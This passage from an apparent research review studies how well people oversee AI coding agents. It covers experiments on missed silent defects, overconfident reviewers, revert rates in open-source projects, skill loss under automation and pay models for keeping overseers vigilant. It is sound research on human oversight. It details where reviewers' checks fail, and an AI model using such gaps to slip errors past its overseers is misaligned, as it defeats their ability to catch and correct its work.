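| Task | What the agent got wrong | Fixed | Average confidence (of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |
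| Attendance | Dropped members who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |

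With about a dozen people per task, the individual rates are rough, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large to be due to chance. The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore mostly reflects the choice of these six defects. If all six had been like the one in billing, the study might have reported that people catch most silent errors.

A product's overall detection rate also depends on what share of its errors are visible. Suppose the clerk fixes every visible error and 39 per cent of the silent ones. If about a third of the agent's errors were visible, the clerk would fix 60 per cent of all errors, the rate assumed in the earlier examples. If only a tenth were visible, the clerk would fix about 45 per cent.

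### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code in some way beyond the required automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and participants' messages to the agent to work out how far each person's checking went.

In the billing task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its work, was a generic check that wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a cancelled charge checked a real requirement, but one that the code already met. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, because the program would return the full charge instead of zero. The participant then had to see that this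 was wrong, correct the code and confirm that the correction worked.

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

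Two more defects were fixed without passing through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28.

Of the 43 defects that stayed in the code, 29 survived because the person did only generic checks or no checks beyond the required ones. Another five survived because the person tested for the wrong problem, five because the person misread evidence that revealed the defect, and four because the repair failed. In the 40 cases where people tested something specific to the task, they produced revealing evidence in 35 and recognised what it meant in 30.

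The five cases of misread evidence resemble the misremembered readings in Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment, but misreading was a minor cause of the programmers' failures. The students in that experiment could click on the readings they needed, while the programmers had to think of the test themselves and most often failed at that step.

These counts depend on one researcher's judgement in classifying the participants' messages and tests. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed 75 per cent of the time. People can also check code by reading it, which leaves little trace in a log. The boundary between generic and specific checks is therefore less certain than the number of defects people fixed.

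### Confidence and other signs of a good check

After each task, participants rated how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 (79 per cent) of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

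A manager who asked the clerk to flag doubtful work would get little help with silent defects. That would make sense if most people who missed a defect had run the code, seen it work, and had no reason to doubt it.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Of the sixteen people who fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, ten gave a higher rating to the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave lower ratings, so a department couldn't use the ratings to pick its best reviewers.

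People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time spent repairing the defect after finding it. The average time spent on a task was also a poor guide to how well people did on it. They fixed the most defects in billing, which took the least time on average, and the fewest in class times, which took longer than most.

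The researchers recorded gaze with smart glasses, heart rate with a watch, and every keystroke and cursor movement. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished people who fixed the defect from those who missed it, but keystrokes did somewhat better. Those who fixed it spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Software that treats a pause in typing as a sign of inattention could therefore flag some of the most careful reviewers.

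Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who have delegated a lot of work to agents may have learned to instruct them well without learning to find their mistakes.

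### Feedback and visible failures

Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They did extra checking just as often in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checking. In the second round, more of their tests were specific to the task, and they interpreted the results more accurately. When they had evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

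Between the rounds, participants learned whether their first three solutions were right. One participant failed a task that had seemed to go well, suspected that the questions contained traps, and checked more carefully afterwards. Practice with the software may also have helped, and the study had no group without feedback that could separate the two effects. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to how an overseer who seldom hears about missed errors will perform. A department that plants known errors to audit its clerks might get results closer to the second-round figure.

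A visible failure might also make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious defect, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive because the second group had only six people.

There is another reason to doubt that a visible failure made people more alert for a short time. People whose silent defect came before the obvious one in the same round fixed 39 per cent of those defects. Temporary alertness should have raised the rate above 39 per cent before it returned to about that level. The observed rate rose only to 50 per cent, then fell to 9. Most of the difference comes from six people's poor results after a correct task, and temporary alertness doesn't explain why they did worse than people who had seen no failure in that round.

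The counts also add up to 13 of 35 defects fixed, or 37 per cent, but the paper gives 40 per cent for all silent defects that followed an obvious one, which would be 14 of 35. One more success among the 11 would double that group's rate. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is too weak to support a rule about how long a clerk stays alert after a crash.

### What so many defects do to the result

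Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment started with defective code, a far higher rate than a usable product would have. Half of the outputs that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. By comparison, if the finance department's agent fails on one task in ten and half of its failures are silent, about one in nineteen outputs without a visible error is wrong.

This difference probably means the experiment overstates how well people catch errors, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The participants also had frequent reminders that the agent could fail. They saw two obvious failures in six tasks, learned halfway through about any silent defects they had missed, and knew that researchers were recording their eyes and hands.

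Other features of the experiment would instead lead participants to catch fewer errors than people doing real work. Nobody would lose money or a job over a faulty class register, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because little seemed to be at stake. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, several of whom said they deliberately checked less when the work mattered less. A payroll clerk may well be more careful. The participants also had no experience of the gym whose records they were handling, while an accountant who deals with refunds every week would probably think to test a refund.

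Each task also required only a single function, which a competent programmer could read from start to finish. A reviewer has many more places to look when an agent changes thirty files. In ordinary work, reviewers therefore probably catch less than 39 per cent of defects this subtle, unless they know the subject well or have a lot to lose. The experiment can't show how much lower the rate is, because it did not vary how often defects occurred.

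### Judging a single line of code

People can still miss errors when they review something shorter than an agent's code. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in alphabetical order, and raises an error if it isn't. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, could judge assertions. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

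The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. They took 97 seconds on average when they accepted a wrong assertion and 123 seconds when they rejected one. Repair work can't explain this difference, as it could in the gym experiment, because participants only had to give a verdict.

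The experiment also included correct assertions, so it shows how often people object to good work. Participants caught 49 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct assertions. In signal detection theory, that is a sensitivity of about 0.6, much lower than the 2 assumed earlier for the clerk. If reviewers performed the same way on 100 assertions, ten of them wrong, they would reject about five of the wrong assertions and 23 of the correct ones. About five of the 72 they accepted would be wrong, so their review would lower the share of wrong assertions from 10 per cent to about 7.

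When only one assertion in ten is wrong, a reviewer with so little sensitivity would make the fewest wrong decisions by accepting practically everything. Rejecting some would make sense only if missing an error did several times as much harm as rejecting good work. Such a reviewer would mostly raise more false alarms by being more vigilant, and needs a better way to distinguish correct assertions from wrong ones.

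Results for individual items again differed widely from the averages. One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, and its wrong assertion failed when the first list contained duplicates. Only 10 per cent of those who saw it noticed the error, while 92 per cent accepted the correct version. On another function, people rejected 82 per cent of the wrong assertions but also 82 per cent of the correct ones. They seem to have judged the assertions by how they looked, and a study with only the wrong version would have made them seem very good at catching errors.

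Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations for the gap between correct and wrong assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or it may be harder to find a flaw in a logical statement than to confirm that it is sound. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included no assertions that people believed a colleague had written. But ten other programmers who thought aloud gave some support to the second. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an example that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. As with the refunds, someone who suspects nothing has little reason to look for such an example.

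A written explanation of the assertion did not improve people's accuracy overall, even when the explanation was exactly right. People did worst when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required. They were correct 54 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent with no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. These incomplete explanations also raised people's confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. An agent's summary of its own work is often incomplete in the same way.

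Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy here, unlike in the gym experiment. The two results may not conflict, because the gym result rests on a few people at each extreme of experience, and reading a dense logical statement is a different skill from testing a function.

### How developers check agents at work

People in an experiment have to hand something in within an hour. To learn what happens on the job, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. They seldom watched it work, perhaps because they had broken the job into pieces small enough for the agent to complete quickly.

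Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that these developers used when reviewing. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed for anything that looked odd. And they trusted the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know.

Any of these could have let the billing defect through. The plan might have said to subtract refunds when the code didn't, and the tests might not have included a refund. A developer skimming the code would have found a line that dealt with refunds and might have moved on. Some also felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, which is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

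Developers differed in how closely they reviewed an agent's work. One read and approved every line of code that was going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes that nobody would keep. The interviews can't measure how many errors either approach caught. They also took place in July and August 2025, when agents generally handled shorter tasks than they do now.

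Surveys suggest that generic checks are common elsewhere too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 accounts of how scientists check code written with AI. Just over half mentioned running the code to see whether it worked without errors. About 19 per cent mentioned reading the code, 7.5 per cent comparing its output with an earlier result, and 2.8 per cent using a suite of tests. A program that ignores refunds can run without errors, so the most common check would miss the mistake. Comparing the output with a known result could catch it if that result included a refund.

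People don't seem to use more kinds of checks when they know an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers described how they verify complicated logic in changes written by people and by AI. They reported using about as many methods for both, but relying less on trust and on explanations when the author was an AI. That seems sensible, given how little the explanations helped Kaufman and Murali's programmers. What reviewers do when they are tired or busy may still differ from what they reported.

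Checking is also tiring. In an experiment summarised in CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, Guangrui Fan and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistant or none. They measured verification effort by signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between windows. The assistants made people faster and more accurate and lowered their reported workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, and the amount of verification partly accounted for the rise. Pauses were also associated with finding silent defects in the gym experiment, so some of what Fan and colleagues counted as a burden may have been the thinking that good review requires.

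Practitioners make similar complaints in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). They say AI-written code is harder to review because it looks polished and because the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do, whereas a colleague can explain why a line is there. These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that an hour-long experiment may miss part of the problem, since a developer may have to review agents' code all day.

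### Defects that pass review in real projects

Open-source projects keep public records of what happens to code after review, so they are a good place to look for errors that reviewers missed. An agent or a person proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers can merge it into the main code or reject it. If a merged change causes trouble, they can revert (undo) it.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. The data come from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents studied were much weaker than today's.

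| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32 per cent less often than people's, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, 34 per cent more often. On this evidence, agents' code as a whole has not failed after review much more often than human code.

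That is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the experiments, because the number of reverts doesn't measure how many errors reviewers caught or missed. Developers sometimes revert good code, often repair bad code without reverting it, and can't revert a defect nobody has noticed. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, and some of those changes may have undone someone else's work.

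Agents also tend to get easier jobs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) sorted 9,428 of the agents' pull requests by subject and found that documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common. A low revert rate could mean that the code was good, that the tasks were simple, or that nobody looked closely. Codex had the lowest rate, but the data contained review records for only 5.4 per cent of its pull requests.

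Merging also doesn't show that someone checked the code well. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) automatically analyzed 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it found were signs of poor structure. Outright bugs were rarer but often severe. Since many projects merge such changes with little or no human involvement, these bugs may have gotten through because nobody reviewed the code as much as because reviewers missed them.

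A rejection does not always mean that the reviewer found an error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7 per cent of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. A maintainer may turn down working code because the project no longer needs it. Counting every rejection as a detected error would therefore greatly overstate how much reviewers catch.

The most useful field evidence comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects that people eventually confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of them before merging and missed the other half. The researchers then gave AI reviewers the original changes without saying that they contained a bug. The best AI reviewer named the bug in its top five comments for 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught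 and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed.

These figures don't give a human detection rate, because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. But they show that many of the bugs human reviewers missed could be found from the code available at the time. The lower figure for missed bugs also suggests that people and AI have trouble with some of the same bugs, so adding an AI reviewer would help less than its overall score implies. The AI's results were up to 25.5 points lower on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

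### Work other than programming

Comparable measurements for agents' office work are scarce. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* quotes a study, published by *Harvard Business Review*, of mental strain among employees who use AI in various jobs. Strain from AI was associated with more errors by employees, and uses that needed more oversight increased the risk of burnout, while handing over repetitive work was associated with lower burnout. But the study counted employees' mistakes in general, not how many of an AI's errors they caught.

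The closest figures come from people checking single answers. Detection rates in Beck and colleagues' study of emissions tables and Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment overlap with the range for silent defects in code. The emissions study shows the same pattern, with people catching errors they can see on the page much more often than errors they have to think of.

The finance clerk could face an error similar to the billing defect. Suppose a supplier issues a credit note for damaged chairs, and the agent files it as a cancelled invoice instead of subtracting it from what the department owes. Every remaining invoice matches its purchase order, and the total adds up. A programmer who suspected this kind of error could enter a made-up refund and see the result in seconds. The clerk would have to know that the supplier had sent a credit note, then find it and trace it through the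 accounts. However, the clerk may remember the damaged chairs and think to check for a credit note.

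## Whether a more reliable agent lets fewer errors through

A clerk will often miss a misfiled credit note, so the finance department may want an agent that files it correctly to begin with. Some writers argue that a better agent could make the department less safe. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes the claim strongly: "Capability and oversight risk rise together." It argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, and that a more capable system leaves them less practice.

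The argument is that when an agent makes fewer errors, its overseer catches a smaller share of them. The overseer also does less of the work, and so loses the understanding and skill needed to recognise a mistake. Keeping the overseer alert becomes more expensive because the overseer so rarely finds anything. The conclusion is that more errors get through and do more harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Overseers could become less attentive, less skilled and more expensive to motivate, yet fewer errors could get through because the agent makes fewer. The argument holds only if overseers' detection rate falls enough to outweigh the agent's improvement.

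### Rarer errors and the share that people catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In Jeremy Wolfe's baggage experiments, the share missed rose about fourfold when targets became fifty times rarer. Because there were far fewer targets, the number missed still fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred images.

Wolfe's targets were no harder to see when they were rare, but an improving agent may stop making visible errors first, leaving a higher proportion of silent ones. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a hundred tasks, five visible and five silent, and the clerk catches every visible error and 39 per cent of the silent ones. The clerk's detection rate is about 70 per cent. If a new version makes only the five silent errors, the detection rate drops to 39 per cent, but about three errors per hundred tasks get through with either version. A falling detection rate therefore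 does not by itself show that more errors are getting through.

Some of the fall may also be sensible, because an overseer should want more evidence before objecting when errors are rarer. The illustrative table below applies the standard signal detection model to two clerks. It assumes that a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm and that each clerk uses the best possible threshold. One clerk has a sensitivity of 2 and the other has 0.6, which is about the sensitivity of the programmers Kaufman and Murali studied when they judged assertions.

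| Agent's reliability | Detection, sensitivity 2 | Uncaught errors, sensitivity 2 | Detection, sensitivity 0.6 | Uncaught errors, sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 1.6% | 62% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 73% | 1.3% | 17% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 42% | 0.6% | about 0% | 1.0% |

Every improvement in the agent reduces the errors that get past the more discerning clerk, while going from 90 to 95 per cent reliability slightly increases the errors that get past the other clerk. But that clerk also wrongly rejects 6 per cent of good work instead of 38 per cent, and the combined loss from both kinds of mistake falls by more than a third. So more errors can get through even when everyone behaves reasonably and the department is better off.

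### How overseers lose understanding and skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument about skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand get worse at it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, and may be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effect of their own adjustments. Yet operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and they need more skill than usual.

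Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has not had that preparation. A clerk who has to sort out a failed batch is similarly unprepared, with no memory of how the agent reached its matches.

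Bainbridge expected some of the damage to come late, because the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and still had the skills, but later generations would not. A clerk who has only ever reviewed the agent's output may therefore oversee it less well than a predecessor who matched invoices by hand for ten years. If so, studies that last a few months will miss much of the problem.

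Her paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. She also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so she concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails on one task in ten gives its clerk more practice than one that fails on one in a thousand, as long as the clerk repairs the failures instead of sending them back to the agent.

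*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns this idea into a formula. Let π be the share of cases that an AI gets wrong, φ the rate at which working on those cases builds a person's skill, and γ the rate at which skill fades on cases the person leaves to the AI. To keep skill constant, the person must work on at least this share of all cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If, for illustration, φ is ten times γ, the person must work on 50 per cent of cases when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and on 91 per cent of cases when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

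The formula counts learning only from cases the AI gets wrong, which seems too strict. A clerk who matches an invoice by hand presumably learns something even if the agent would have matched it correctly. *The Institutional Window* also considers the possibility that checking a correct output builds some skill. The required share still rises as the AI improves, but if people learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, it rises only from about 15 to 17 per cent in the same example. The size of the problem therefore depends mainly on how much people learn from cases the AI gets right, which the model leaves open.

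### The lumberjack dispute

Many of the relevant experiments tested what happens when automation does more of a job, which is different from doing the same job more reliably. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the job is automated. A program that flags doubtful invoices has a low degree, one that proposes a match has a higher one, and an agent that makes the match and enters it in the accounts has a higher one still.

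A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. People also had poorer awareness of what the system and its surroundings were doing. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, which shares three authors with the meta-analysis, calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as AI agents routinely do, although only six of the studies crossed that boundary.

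Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether the effect occurs in realistic work. Licensed nuclear operators carried out procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the researchers found neither the expected fall in workload nor the expected loss of performance during failures.

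Wickens and colleagues replied that the study didn't properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the system supporting the operators. In the study, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures that supported the operators kept working. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed real differences, and it didn't measure routine performance. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop when the system did more.

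The objection about the valve matters most for agents, because an overseer has to notice the agent's own mistakes. In the nuclear study, the software worked and helped operators with a fault elsewhere, as an agent might help a clerk with a supplier's mistake. Still, the study is evidence that skilled people don't always lose track of a process when a machine does more of it. The meta-analysis included few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces.

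The dispute also matters little when an agent only becomes more reliable. If a new agent does the same matching with fewer errors, the degree of automation stays the same, and the lumberjack effect gives no particular reason to expect the clerk to get worse. The effect becomes relevant if the department also lets the new agent approve payments.

### Evidence of skill loss with AI

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight needs. People who review an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives than people who do the work themselves, and newcomers may never learn enough to take over. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if that feedback includes careless approvals, training may reinforce the results of poor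 oversight. Their position paper draws some of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It gives good reason to expect skill loss but can't show how large the loss is or whether a more reliable agent causes more of it.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

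The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those still done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

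The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients differed somewhat. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference would not explain the fall. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for several such factors. But the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many growths they find.

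The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that, even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, but a change in the patients or in how the doctors worked could also explain the drop. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

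Other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with software in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without the software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept a high detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

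Even a clear loss of unaided skill would show only how well doctors cope without the software, whereas overseers have to catch its mistakes while it is running. Doctors who have become worse at finding growths will probably be worse at noticing that the software has missed one, but comparing unaided examinations doesn't measure that directly. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't compare more reliable software with less reliable software, so their result can't show that greater reliability speeds up the loss.

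### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that oversight becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives this result as a special case of a broader model.

In this model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. A worker chooses how much effort e to put into checking, from 0 to 1, and catches and corrects an error with probability q(e). Each increase in effort improves detection less than the last and adds more to the worker's burden, c(e). An error gets through with probability p(1 − q(e)), and otherwise the result is correct. The employer can't observe effort, so pays according to whether results are correct. The worker knows p, cares only about pay and effort, and can't be paid a negative amount for a task.

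If the employer pays a bonus B for each correct result, and the worker isn't averse to risk, the worker chooses the effort at which

B × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra pay from trying slightly harder, and the right side is the extra cost. Halving the AI's error rate halves the left side, so the employer has to double the bonus to get the same effort.

In an illustrative case, a clerk catches a share e of errors through effort worth e² pounds per invoice, so catching 80 per cent takes effort worth 64 pence. To induce this effort, the department must pay the clerk £16 for every correct invoice if the agent is 90 per cent reliable, £32 if it is 95 per cent reliable, and £160 if it is 99 per cent reliable. The bonus is so large because, at 99 per cent reliability, a clerk who does nothing still earns it on 99 invoices in a hundred.

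The absurd figures come largely from paying for each invoice separately. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. But for more flexible rules and the same kind of worker, the minimum payment they derive grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When reliability goes from 90 to 99 per cent, 1/p rises tenfold but its logarithm only doubles. Suppose the department with the 99 per cent agent pays £195 for each batch of 100 invoices with no errors, and nothing for any other batch. A clerk who works equally hard on every invoice would again choose to catch 80 per cent of the errors, but would earn only about £1.60 per invoice on average. However, the department would have to find out whether every invoice in the batch was right, which is the job it hired the clerk to do.

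Yin and colleagues propose paying the clerk for catching seeded errors, which the employer puts in the work on purpose. If one invoice in twenty contains a seeded error, a £32 bonus for each one caught would produce the same effort, at an average of £1.28 per invoice, however reliable the agent is. This works only if the clerk can't tell seeded errors from real ones. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

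The model also leaves out pride in one's work, fear of dismissal and a manager who can see whether the clerk opened the purchase order. Knowledge at Wharton, which summarises Bastani and Cachon's research, advises leaders that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a model in which workers care only about pay and effort can't establish it.

Experiments offer some evidence that people try less hard when an AI is better. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés. Those with lower-quality AI were less likely to choose its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard D3. It makes sense to follow a better AI more often, so this result alone doesn't show that recruiters with better AI checked too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky,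 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. It also estimated that it was best to let the AI decide those cases alone and leave the uncertain ones to people, so some of the lost effort may have had little value.

Detection may not fall gradually as incentives weaken. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proposes a model in which tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. After an upgrade, some clerks in a department might therefore still check carefully while others of nearly equal ability have stopped.

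In several models, a more reliable AI can make the final result worse. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which improving an AI can hurt a firm by reducing human effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the outcome depends partly on how workers misjudge the AI's ability. Whether a better AI makes results worse in a given workplace depends on how much the AI and people's behavior change.

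### How far detection has to fall

Suppose an agent's reliability rises from R₁ to R₂ while its overseer's detection rate falls from d₁ to d₂. The uncaught-error rate, the share of errors multiplied by the share missed, rises only if

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁) > (1 − R₁) / (1 − R₂)

A more reliable agent lets more errors through only if the share of errors that the overseer misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

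| | Reliability | Detection rate | Uncaught-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 90% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Much better agent, same work | 99% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Slightly better agent, same work | 95% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Better agent, harder work | 90% | 40% | 6.0% |

With the much better agent, the clerk misses 70 per cent of errors instead of 20 per cent, but there are only a tenth as many errors, so the uncaught-error rate falls by nearly two thirds. The slightly better agent halves the number of errors, but the share missed rises two and a half times, from 20 to 50 per cent, so the uncaught-error rate rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. It would have stayed at 2 per cent if detection had fallen only to 60 per cent.

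An overseer can't miss more than all of the errors, so a large enough improvement in the agent will let fewer through on the same work, however careless the overseer becomes. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent reliable and a clerk catches 80 per cent of its errors, so that errors get through in 2 per cent of cases. If the agent's reliability rises above 98 per cent, fewer will get through even if the clerk stops checking. If the clerk now catches only 39 per cent, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, reliability only has to rise above about 94 per cent. The argument that better systems make oversight worse is thus strongest where oversight is currently good and the improvement is modest, because people who already miss most errors can't get much worse at catching them.

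This also limits what follows from the contracting paradox. If the department gets the 99 per cent agent and stops checking because vigilance has become too expensive, its uncaught-error rate will still fall from 2 to 1 per cent, though a clerk as vigilant as before would have cut it to 0.2 per cent. If it gets the 95 per cent agent and stops checking, the rate will rise to 5 per cent.

A lower rate of uncaught errors can still produce more of them in total if the department processes more tasks. On the same illustrative figures, 1,000 tasks with the original agent leave 20 uncaught errors, but if the much better agent leads the department to process 5,000 tasks, 35 get through. The total rises whenever volume grows by a factor of more than about 2.9. Expected damage per task rises if the damage from each uncaught error grows by more than that factor, for example because the department applies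 the agent to larger invoices.

The department may still have made the right decision despite the 15 extra errors. If people would otherwise have done the additional 4,000 tasks by hand and got 2 per cent of them wrong, they would have made 80 errors in those tasks alone. If nobody would have done them, the department has to compare the value of the extra work with the damage from the extra errors. A clerk with five times as many tasks also has only a fifth as long for each, and if the clerk stops checking as a result, 50 errors will get through.

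### When users delegate harder work

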